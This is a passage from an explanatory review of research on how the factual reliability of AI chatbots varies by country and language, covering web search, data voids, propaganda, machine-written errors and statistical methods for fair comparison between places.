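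*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight older models in seven languages with multiple-choice questions about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. The models usually did best in English, often even on questions about a country with a different main language. GPT-4 located 96% of the monuments correctly in English and 81% in Chinese. But the models sometimes answered more accurately about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they handled German and Spanish better than Chinese, Hindi or Japanese. Greater skill in a country's language therefore does not always bring more accurate answers about that country. The comparison between countries is loose because each has its own list of monuments and wars. The test also includes no country in Africa or South America.

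These results seem to conflict with the frontier models' advantage in the original language in *INCLUDE-2.0*. Newer models are better than older ones at languages other than English, which could explain the difference, as could the direction of translation. Almeida et al. and Tanwar et al. wrote their questions in English and used software to translate them, whereas the exam questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* were originally in local languages. In all three tests, the leading models tended to do better in the questions' original language. In *NaijaFacts*, however, the questions were originally in Nigerian languages and most models still did best in English, so its language effect is hard to attribute to translation.

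### A study of 30 languages that found no link

There is some evidence that models hallucinate more in certain languages. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had models write biographies in 19 languages and found that hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages.

A larger study then found no such pattern. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, put 51,133 questions in 30 languages to 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered at length, and a separate detector model marked the tokens it judged to be hallucinated. The researchers corrected for the detector's own mistakes with this formula:

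hallucination rate = (P × H) / (R × N) × 100

H is the number of tokens the detector marked as hallucinated, and N is the number the model wrote. Dividing by N keeps longer answers from counting as worse just because they are long. P is the detector's precision, the share of marked tokens that are hallucinated. R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens it marks.

The rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia. Sindhi, with about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%. This is more striking because the models were small, and in *NaijaFacts* a change of language reduced the performance of weaker models the most.

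The choice of questions could hide a real difference. The researchers drew them from each language's own Wikipedia, using only articles that were long enough, had enough collaborative editing and carried no warning about missing sources. They aimed for about 1,000 articles per language but got 984 in German and only 519 in Sindhi. The Sindhi articles are the best-developed part of a small encyclopedia, while the German ones are a tiny sample of a huge one, and many are probably about obscure subjects. If so, the German questions were harder, which would raise the German rate and narrow any gap. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has compared how well known the subjects were.

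The study has two clearer limitations. It left out Amharic and Hausa because even GPT-4 wrote them too badly to produce test data, and Amharic is one of the two languages with the largest drops in *TiEBe*. The rate also doesn't measure how much of the question a model answered. Models wrote less in languages they knew less well, and a short, vague answer can have a low rate and still be useless.

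The correction for the detector's mistakes also greatly affects the Hebrew rate. The detector caught only 33% of the Hebrew hallucinations in its test, so the formula multiplies the marked share by about 2.5, compared with 1.2 for Sindhi. Without the correction, the rates would be roughly 6.7% and 4.9%. The 33% figure comes from errors that GPT-4 inserted on purpose, and there were no human labels in Hebrew to check it against.

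The result is still not evidence for a link between the amount of text in a language and how much of an answer is false. Among languages with a moderate or large presence on the web, the first does not seem to predict the second. The small differences for most countries in *TiEBe* are consistent with that. The large language effects appear in Yoruba, Amharic and Tok Pisin, which the study behind that result did not cover.

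Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, did find a large difference between languages, but on another task. They gave five models a Wikipedia article that contained the answer and measured the share of replies with at least one unsupported token, which was 1 to 7% in English and 18 to 60% in Icelandic. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the models had the article. The figures may exaggerate the difference, since the automatic classifier probably raises more false alarms in Icelandic, and Icelandic text splits into more tokens that it can wrongly mark as unsupported.

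### The same elections in English and Spanish

AI models can give worse answers about a well-documented country in Spanish than in English, even though Spanish has far more text online than Yoruba or Icelandic. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested this in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. In June 2026 they asked six models, with web search switched on, 15 questions that an ordinary voter might ask about each of ten American states, on matters such as registration, identification and postal voting. They asked each question in both English and Spanish, so that the language changed while the place stayed the same.

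Of 900 answers in each language, 71% were accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Muse Spark, Meta's model, fell from 61% to 38%. Each question ran only once, so individual models' scores are rough, but a 16-point gap over this many answers is too large to be chance.

Incomplete answers account for 10 of the 16 points in the gap. These answers got the central fact right but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or an exception. The other 6 points came from outdated or inaccurate answers, which rose from 12% to 18%. A test that checked only the central fact would have missed most of the gap. This may be one reason the gap is so much wider than the differences Almeida and colleagues found for most countries, since their questions needed only a short answer.

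According to ISD, de la Fuente suggested that the models are less precise in Spanish because fewer sources are available. If that is right, the cause is again thin online coverage, but in a language rather than of a place. Spanish pages may also be slower to reflect changes in election rules, and the states were chosen partly because their rules had recently changed. A model could avoid both problems by searching in English and answering in Spanish, as long as it translates the exceptions and deadlines as well as the main point.

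## What web search repairs and what it leaves

Most of the tests so far made models answer from memory. Current assistants usually search the web as well, and a model answers far better when it has the right page. This is a reason to think the reliability gap is temporary, because a chatbot that can look up Monywa's hospital does not need to have learned about it in training.

The best evidence for this view comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February 2026, they collected each day's articles from six regional services of BBC News, had Gemini 3 Flash turn them into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, and put these to six chatbots, typically within a day of publication. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly with web search on, while scores without it were 51 to 61%. The events were too recent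 for the models to have learned about them, and blind guessing among five options would score only 20%, so the options must have revealed a good deal about the answers.

Accuracy also varied little between most regions, and only on questions from the BBC's Hindi service was it much lower. Accuracy on questions from the BBC's French-language African service was within 2.4 points of accuracy on those from its service for the United States and Canada, whereas the gap between Nigeria and Britain in *NaijaFacts* was about 30 points.

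In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) tested the ideal case for web search by giving three models the 600 *Global-Liar* statements, slightly updated, each with the article that settled it. The models judged at least 97% of statements correctly in every region, and their accuracy was at most two points lower for the Global South than for the Global North. When they relied on memory alone, the gap was 14 to 19 points.

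Both studies guaranteed that a page with the answer existed. Suzgun and colleagues drew every question from a newly published BBC article, and search engines index the BBC well. Coelho and colleagues supplied AFP's own fact-check for each false statement, so the models only had to read the verdict. There may be no such page for a question about Monywa's hospital. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. On the American counties in *LocalBench*, search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 4.3 points.

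### From the question to the right page

Web search can correct a chatbot's answer only if the chatbot runs a search. In the Latin American study by Kerche and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity Sonar searched on every question, while Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku decided case by case. A model that decides case by case may not search if it has high confidence in a wrong answer, such as the wrong opening year for Monywa's hospital.

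Access to search can also make chatbots less willing to admit ignorance. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false stories in the news. The chatbots repeated the false story in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same period, as the chatbots began to search the live web, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Answers that neither refused nor repeated the story rose from 51% to 65%, so of the 31 points that had been refusals, 14 became better answers and 17 became false ones.

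When a chatbot does search, most errors come from not finding the right page. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify the 1,497 errors in their test. The search had found nothing useful in 38.8% of them, and a page on the same subject with different details in 32.7%. Misreading a correct page accounted for only 3.3%. These shares are approximate because all three models agreed on just over half of the cases. The searches that found nothing useful tended to concern very local matters, like the date of a provincial hospital.

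The Hindi results show that chatbots can have trouble finding a page even when it exists. All six did worst in Hindi, getting 79.3% of the questions right overall, compared with at least 88.9% for every other service. When they answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, but the search returned English pages that gave 10 to 12%.

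Suzgun and colleagues count the English figure as an error, although it may be right for another year or definition. Part of the Hindi gap may therefore come from disagreement between sources. Another part arises because the Hindi service ran more local, transport and education news, which the chatbots handled worse in every region. The gap narrowed but remained when the researchers compared stories on the same topic.

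Searching across languages can also help. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield describes chatbots that found and summarised a correction that existed only in Turkish. A Burmese page could likewise answer an English question about Monywa, if the search finds it.

Some pages are closed to chatbots. The BBC bars AI companies' crawlers and has threatened legal action, which probably explains why GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet almost never cited it. They still scored 85.0% and 90.4%, because other outlets had reported the same facts. If a town's only newspaper blocks crawlers, chatbots have no other local paper to get the story from.

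### Whose pages the answer draws on

When a search returns several pages, the system still has to choose among them. To study these choices, Kerche and colleagues sent 49,207 requests to four language models and to Google, Bing and Yahoo about events of April and May 2025 in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. They then identified the home country of each news outlet returned.

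For local users, who searched from inside the country in its own language, 41.3% of the outlets the search engines returned were domestic. Every model returned a smaller share of domestic outlets.

| Model (local users) | Domestic share, compared with the average search engine | Effective number of outlets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 points | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 points | 29 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 points | 42 |
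| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 points | 18 |

The last column gives the effective number of outlets, which is lower when a model relies more heavily on the same few. An effective number of 16 means that if someone picks two answers about the same country at random, then one outlet from each, the chance of picking the same outlet twice is 1 in 16. Among the search engines, the figure was 24 for Google, 45 for Yahoo and 54 for Bing, so two of the models drew on a wider range than Google did. For people who asked in English, every model drew on a narrower range than any of the search engines.

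Results for other kinds of users were mixed. Tourists got a share of domestic outlets 5.9 points higher from GPT-4o mini than from the search engines, and 7.6 points lower from Grok 3. Only local users got a smaller domestic share from all four models.

The domestic share generally rose with the number of web addresses registered under a country's own suffix, such as .br for Brazil. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where it averaged more than half in every system. People in countries with a small domestic web therefore depended more on foreign reporting, whichever tool they used.

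The 41.3% is probably too low as a measure of how search engines treat local news, because some of the events were not local. Among the paper's sample questions, one filed under Mexico is about weekend events in the Quad Cities, in the American Midwest, and one filed under Brazil is about Hamas releasing a hostage. The differences between systems are more reliable, since all of them received the same questions. But the comparison uses every page in the search engines' top ten results and only the pages that GPT-4o mini cited. The four models are also old.

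Kerche and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right. A domestic outlet is not always more accurate than a foreign one, especially where the government controls the press. But a foreign outlet is unlikely to publish a local clinic's opening hours or the result of a local council vote.

### When the search finds too little

After finding a page, a model has to read it and write an answer. Models do this well in English and less well in other languages, as Thoresen and Smart's results in Icelandic suggest. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment on news in five languages in which models answered 61.6% of questions correctly from English translations of the documents and 57.6% from the originals. Answers can also go beyond their sources. NPR reports on a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's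 AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

A larger problem arises when the pages don't settle the question. Coelho and colleagues tested this by letting the same three models look things up in Wikipedia. Each model worked as an agent, choosing its own lookups. It named an article or a section, read the text that came back, and could repeat this up to 15 times before answering "true", "false" or "unclear". The researchers counted "unclear" as wrong.

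| Model | Set-up | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | From memory | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia agent | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | Correct article supplied | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From memory | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia agent | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correct article supplied | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.7 |
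| Llama 3.3 70B | From memory | 89.0% | 75.3% | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wikipedia agent | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct article supplied | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.4 |

Coelho and colleagues conclude that access to Wikipedia lowered accuracy and widened the regional gap, though the gap widened for Claude and slightly for Llama, but not for GPT-4o. They also say GPT-4o and Claude did worse than random guessing, which is true only because they count "unclear" answers as wrong. With Wikipedia, Claude's "unclear" answers rose from 49 to 285, while its incorrect verdicts fell from 42 to 24. GPT-4o's incorrect verdicts fell from 26 to 7. When Claude gave a verdict, it was right 92% of the time with or without Wikipedia.

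With Wikipedia, these models therefore answered "unclear" more often but did not give more false verdicts. Claude's "unclear" answers were mostly about Southern statements. It judged 102 of the 300 Southern statements correctly. Since it gave only 24 false verdicts in total, it must have answered "unclear" to at least 174 Southern statements (58%), and so to at most 111 Northern ones (37%). It had judged many of these statements correctly from memory. It probably treated a lack of information in Wikipedia as a reason for doubt, and Wikipedia has less information about Africa than about Europe.

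These models date from 2024, and looking up Wikipedia articles by name is much cruder than a modern web search. GPT-4o, for example, tried to retrieve a "Controversies" section from the article on Vladimir Putin, which had none, and then had to guess another heading. A better search tool would find more evidence, but a model would still have to respond in some way when the search found none.

A stricter system can treat missing evidence as a sign that a claim is false. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlobalLies, a dataset covering 195 countries and eight languages, to measure how readily models write up false claims as fact. Llama 3.3 70B did so more readily for countries with lower human development. The correlation was −0.355, so development accounts for about 13% of the variation between countries. The study used human development as a stand-in for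 online presence, which it did not measure. The result is not direct evidence of missing knowledge, because a model may write up a claim that it could recognise as false.

Khan and colleagues then added a check that searched the web and let the model write only if the retrieved documents supported the claim. This cut the output of false claims by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones because the documents often neither supported nor contradicted them. The check was most accurate on claims about the United States and remained inaccurate in Igbo. If no page mentions a new clinic in rural Nepal, such a check cannot distinguish a true report of its opening from an invented one.

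### Data voids

A search that finds one bad page can do more harm than a search that finds nothing. Researchers call a topic a data void when it has so few reputable pages that poor ones dominate the search results. They first applied the term to search engines, but it also fits chatbots that rely on them.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues examined whether data voids explain why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda. NewsGuard had reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. It suggested the network was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with false stories so that they would enter training data or search results. In April, Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions several times, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers.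 Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it.

Almost all of those 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids and against grooming. But the test was small, and only three of its 13 questions concerned claims that major outlets had widely debunked. Both explanations could also be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes earlier findings that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. A planted story is most likely to reach the top of the search results when there are few other pages on the subject.

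Voids are likely in thinly covered places and small languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. State media are not always wrong, but when they are, there is little to contradict them in a language with few independent pages.

The user's question can also contain the falsehood. When Suzgun and colleagues added a subtle false premise to their questions, models' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. To correct a false premise about Monywa, a model would need a page that contradicts it.

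*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports more favourable results from a test NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put all 30 to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

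The 7% and 15% figures are based on different standards, both lenient. A page of search results passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the story uncritically, even if the user had to pick it out from several false ones. A chatbot's answer counted as an outright failure only if it got nothing right, and roughly a fifth of the answers were only partly right. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story to the French magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could not confirm the numbers. Still, the result counts against the idea that chatbots are generally more likely to repeat false stories than the search engines they use.

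NewsGuard's test is weaker evidence about topics with little credible coverage, because its researchers had already written a fact-check of every story and all the questions were in English. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false stories with little such coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest, so they failed more than three times as often without a fact-check. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, which could explain some of the difference.

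The answers can also be worse in other languages. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated the false figure and cited the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Copilot cited a fake news site in a network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. Because the chatbots differ, this comparison does not isolate the effect of language, but it shows how much the answers depend on which pages the search returns.

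### Machine-written errors that return as evidence

Chatbots can also help fill a void with their own mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for Monywa's hospital, and the owner of a travel site pastes it into an article. A search engine indexes the article, and the next person who asks gets the same wrong year, now with a citation. If other sites copy the year, it looks better supported, and developers may later train new models on those pages.

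The same mistake about a hospital in Toronto would do little harm if 50 other pages gave the right year. But if only one page gives the right year for Monywa's hospital, a wrong page leaves the chatbot with two dates and little basis for choosing between them.

Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which found that about 9% of new articles were partly or wholly written by AI. The newspapers rarely disclosed this. Smaller local outlets, which are the most likely to be the only source on a small town, published a disproportionate share. The audit did not count errors, so it does not show how many false statements entered the record this way.

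In a 2024 test, whose results the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, chatbots used AI-written falsehoods as evidence. The test used 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites that generated their articles with AI and posed as local newspapers, with names such as the *Boston Times*. Chatbots repeated the stories as fact in 152 of 570 answers and with a disclaimer in another 29, or 32% in total. Some treated the fake newspapers as genuine sources. Lawfare describes the same process, in which AI systems reinforce a false story once it has spread across enough of the fringe sites they summarise.

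An accidental loop is harder to document than that network's deliberate lies, because someone would have to trace an error from a chatbot's answer to a published page and back into another answer. Small-language Wikipedias are a likely place for one to form. Bots have already inflated the article count of the Cebuano edition, and a wrong date in a machine-translated article can go uncorrected for years if few editors read the language. Chatbots also rely heavily on Wikipedia, although in the test by Suzgun and colleagues they cited the English edition most, which has far more people to correct it.

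Accurate pages can spread in the same way. NPR reports that, according to Wack and other researchers, fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers. If the Monywa hospital published a dated history on its own website, search engines could find it and later models could be trained on it. That page would change models' answers far more than another page about Toronto's hospital would.

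## How to compare reliability between places fairly

Some of the results so far reflect the tests more than the models. London scored below Kabul in one comparison and Africa scored above Europe in another, probably because of the choice of questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot is less reliable about Monywa than about Toronto needs enough questions of equal difficulty, correct answers to mark against, and a grader that is equally accurate about both cities. All of these are harder to get for Monywa, which has less online coverage.

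### Questions of equal difficulty

The simplest method is to write one question and change only the name of the place, as Moayeri and colleagues did in *WorldBench*. However, the difficulty may still differ between places. A question about access to electricity is trivial for Norway but hard for Chad, and a question about a city's oldest metro line is meaningless if the city has no metro.

Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked six models, including GPT-5, for the same four facts (headquarters, founding year, industry and key people) about 2,135 companies on 15 stock indices worldwide. Answering from memory, the models did better on large English-speaking markets than on smaller ones. But a model can guess that a Ghanaian company has its headquarters in Accra without having learned anything about it. The questions were also multiple-choice, and the researchers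 picked plausible wrong options using software built mainly for English, which they acknowledge may make those options easier to rule out in other markets. Both problems would make the gap look smaller than it is.

*NaijaFacts* substitutes the nearest British equivalent when a question about Nigeria would sound unnatural for Britain. Its English-only test of all 54 African countries has 118 to 125 questions per country, with the mix of subjects and answer types fixed in advance. The fixed mix stops one country from getting all the easy subjects, but it can't make each question equally hard.

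### Legal problems matched by function

Reliability on legal questions is hard to compare because no two places have the same statutes. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from comparative law called functionalism. They started from a practical problem and compared how different legal systems answer it.

The researchers took 100 real problems from a Reddit forum for legal advice: 25 each on housing, employment and family matters, and 25 on crime and traffic. They shortened each one and removed words that revealed the place, such as "DMV", an American term for the office that licenses drivers. One problem asks how long a landlord can keep a deposit after the tenant has left. The researchers set every problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn and gave it to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in late 2024. Each model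 had to answer the problem, and cite and summarise the exact provision that supported its answer. They asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent reply.

Two lawyers then looked up the provisions. They called a summary accurate if it was right in all essential respects, a minor hallucination if it was right in most (or, for example, cited the wrong subsection), and a major hallucination otherwise. The last column below is recalculated from their counts.

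| Place | Accurate | Minor | Major | No law cited | Hallucinated, of all replies | Hallucinated, of replies citing a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 45% | 50% |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 55% | 61% |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 61% | 68% |

If the models were equally accurate about all three cities, differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, according to the researchers' test. But the test treats three models' replies to the same problem as independent, which they aren't, so the true probability is less certain.

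Eighty-six replies stated that no written law applied, and 75 of them came from Gemini. The lawyers labeled these replies separately instead of marking them right or wrong, but the published hallucination rates count them in the total number of replies. Gemini's published rate is 53%, slightly better than Claude's 56%. Among replies that cited a law, Gemini's rate was 71% and Claude's was still 56%. Gemini cited no law for 25 of the 100 Los Angeles problems, while Claude cited one for all of them.

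The results for Sydney fit the explanation that models hallucinate more about laws that are less written about. Employment law in Australia is mostly federal, and the models hallucinated on 41% of Sydney's employment problems, compared with 43% in Los Angeles. Australian states make their own housing law, and the models hallucinated on 79% of Sydney's housing problems, compared with 55% in Los Angeles. All 32 replies that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained a hallucination, compared with 39% of those that cited the federal employment act. More people presumably write about a law that covers all of Australia than about one that covers a single state. Curran and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

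Matching by function doesn't make the problems equally hard. Most people on the forum are American, so the problems are probably typical of American life, and the models' training data may include similar threads about California. The replies also cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, because California puts most of its law into a few large codes. A model has to choose among more statutes to help a Londoner, which puts the Londoner at a disadvantage for a different reason than thin coverage.

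### When the reference answer is wrong

A test can mark a true statement as false if its answer key is wrong, and this is more likely for countries with weak official statistics. In nearly six out of ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old (Prinsloo and Stacy 2026, in the World Bank report *Data for Development*). The Bank first estimated Nigeria's 2022 poverty rate at 34.8% by projecting a 2018 survey forward. A new survey later put the rate at 41.8%.

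On *WorldBench*'s error scale, a model that answered 41.8% would have had an error of 0.17 against the projection, which is larger than the whole gap of 0.145 between North America and sub-Saharan Africa in that test. Poverty was not among its eleven statistics, but GDP was. Ghana's reported GDP rose by more than 60% in 2010 when the country updated its method, so a model that gave the old figure would have an error of at least 0.375 against the new one.

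Even a country's population can be uncertain, which makes it hard to score a model's answer. The *National Population Estimate 2021* from Papua New Guinea's National Statistical Office, which used satellite images and household surveys, gives 11,781,559 people. The 2024 census counted 10,185,363, according to RNZ's *Papua New Guinea's population surpasses 10 million, census data reveals* (2025), which also cites a scholar's view that the census fell short of United Nations standards. The Lowy Institute's *PNG needs a census, not more population estimates* describes a leaked UN report that had put the figure at 17 million. If a model answers 11.8 million, it is correct by the 2021 estimate but about 16% too high by the census.

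The World Bank also scores countries on the quality of their statistics, and the two highest-scoring regions, North America and Europe with Central Asia, are the ones where *WorldBench* found the smallest errors. Regional averages alone therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the quality of the figures. Poor figures can also hide a model's errors, because a model that repeats an outdated figure from its training text is marked correct if the test uses the same figure.

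One remedy is to name the source and year in the question. *NaijaFacts* records both for every answer, and its 54-country test takes each statistic from the same source for every country. Naming the source makes the marking consistent, but it changes the question from how many people live in Papua New Guinea to what number a certain document gives. For a test of factual reliability, it seems better to accept any answer within the range of credible published figures, and to drop the question if that range is very wide.

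Reference answers from Wikipedia have faults too. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports a manual check of 2,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, which found that 201 were ambiguous or unsupported by the articles. Suppose 10% of the questions about one country are faulty and 2% of those about another. A model that gets 80% of the sound questions right for both countries, and is marked wrong on all the faulty ones, would appear about 6 points less accurate for the first country.

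### Facts that never enter the test

A test built from Wikipedia can miss a reliability gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wikipedia contains 80% of the facts people ask about Toronto and 20% of those they ask about Monywa. For both cities, a model gets 80% of the facts in Wikipedia right and 30% of the others. Its accuracy on all the facts people ask about is then 70% for Toronto and 40% for Monywa, but a test drawn only from Wikipedia would show 80% for both.

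Real users often ask about things that Wikipedia lacks. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, collected 7,917 names of people, places, products and other things from real conversations with chatbots, and 52% had no Wikipedia page. The 15 models they tested, all now old, hallucinated more about those. But Zhao and colleagues also had to drop every name for which a web search found no usable page, since they had nothing to check the answers against. The same problem affected *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an audit of encyclopedia articles written by models, in which 28.2% of one group of subjects had no usable evidence on the web. (Some of those subjects may not exist, because models proposed them.)

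Missing data can have a similar effect inside a test. Havaldar and Santus found key people for only 1,619 of their 2,165 company records, because Wikipedia's summary boxes are often incomplete. If the gaps are mostly in smaller markets, their questions about those markets cover the best-documented firms.

Sampling the questions people actually ask is a good idea, but a random sample would contain little about poor countries. Prinsloo and Stacy report that ChatGPT use per internet user is 50 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. A researcher would have to draw a fixed number of questions for each place. It would be even better to choose subjects at random from a list that doesn't depend on the web, such as a health ministry's register of hospitals. Somebody may then have to telephone the hospital in Monywa to learn when it opened. That is slow and expensive, but skipping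 it would leave out the facts that models are least likely to know.

Selection can also exaggerate a gap. For *NaijaFacts*, Nigerian experts supplied the Nigerian answers, while an AI research tool found the British and American ones online before the experts checked them. The British and American answers are therefore limited to those an AI tool could find, though this probably makes little difference for national statistics.

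### How many questions a place needs

A score based on a few questions is only a rough estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*TiEBe*, a test of news events by Almeida and colleagues, has 59 English questions about Papua New Guinea and 3,228 about the United States. About 95% of the time, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. At 50% accuracy, the standard error for Papua New Guinea is 6.5 points, so the margin is ±13 points, compared with ±2 points for the United States.

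The margin on the difference between the two countries is also about 13 points, and more American questions would barely reduce it. Reducing Papua New Guinea's own margin to 5 points would take about 385 questions, but Wikipedia's yearly pages list only 65 events there. Yet *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for calculating error bars, notes that most published evaluations omit them.

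The formula is valid only if the questions are independent. If 59 questions come from 20 reports, and a model tends to get all the questions from a report right or all of them wrong, the margin is closer to that for 20 questions, or ±22 points. Miller found that allowing for such groups in real tests made the standard error up to three times as large. *NaijaFacts* takes most of its Nigerian answers from one survey, while the largest source for the American answers supplies only 26 of the 100, so the Nigerian score is based on fewer independent facts.

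Matched questions help here. Miller recommends that researchers who compare two models on the same questions subtract the scores question by question, and the same method works for two places. The standard error of the difference is then:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors for the two places, and r is the correlation between their scores on matching questions. With 100 questions per place and 50% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference is ±14 points if r is 0 and ±10 if r is 0.5.

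Asking each question several times also reduces the margin of error. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, six attempts at each reduce it by a third. For Papua New Guinea, that would mean a drop from ±13 to about ±9. The gain is smaller if a model gives the same answer every time, and repetition can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 59 facts.

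### Borrowing information from other places

Small samples are especially misleading in a ranking. Suppose a model is exactly 50% accurate about each of 200 countries, and a researcher asks 30 questions about each. By chance alone, the lowest country would score around 25% and the highest around 75%, so a map of the results would show large differences in accuracy where there are none.

Partial pooling reduces this problem by moving each country's score towards the average of a group:

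estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy among the countries in the group, and the researcher estimates it from the data. A country with many questions has a small standard error, so its own score gets nearly all the weight. The next table assumes a group average of 50%, a τ of 10 points and a country that scores 30%.

| Questions | Margin of error | Weight on own score | Pooled estimate |
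|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | 0.29 | 44% |
| 59 | ±13 points | 0.70 | 36% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.94 | 31% |
| 3,228 | ±2 points | 0.99 | 30% |

Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they assume that nothing known in advance sets a country apart from its group. If Papua New Guinea is in a group with Australia and New Zealand, pooling pulls its estimate up towards theirs and hides part of the gap.

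A regression can replace the group average with a prediction based on, say, online coverage, income and the type of question. This is more accurate if those factors predict accuracy. But a researcher who uses income to predict the scores of poorly sampled countries can't cite the estimates as evidence that accuracy follows income, because the regression built that pattern into them. It is safest to publish the raw scores and the number of questions next to any pooled estimate.

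### Who marks the answers

Most large tests use another language model as the grader, and its mistakes can change the measured gap between places. Almeida and colleagues had a person also mark a sample of 200 answers graded by DeepSeek-V3. The person accepted 117 and the model accepted 106. They disagreed on 23 answers, with the model rejecting 17 that the person had accepted and accepting 6 that the person had rejected.

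If those error rates were the same for every country, they would shrink the measured gaps by about a fifth, so that a true gap of 40 points would appear as 31. Uneven error rates are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers about the United States and 25% of those about Papua New Guinea, perhaps because it doesn't recognise alternative spellings of local names. A model that is 60% accurate about both countries would then appear 12 points less accurate about Papua New Guinea. The sample of 200 has only about nine answers per region, too few to show whether this happened.

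A model that grades answers from memory is likely to share the weaknesses of the models it grades. Every model Coelho and colleagues tested judged claims from the Global North more accurately than claims from the Global South. A grader therefore needs the reference answer, with accepted spellings and variants, for every place. In *NaijaFacts*, Claude Opus 5 graded all the answers, including its own, and the researchers left human grading to later work. Their result would be more trustworthy if Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa speakers had checked a sample of the grades.

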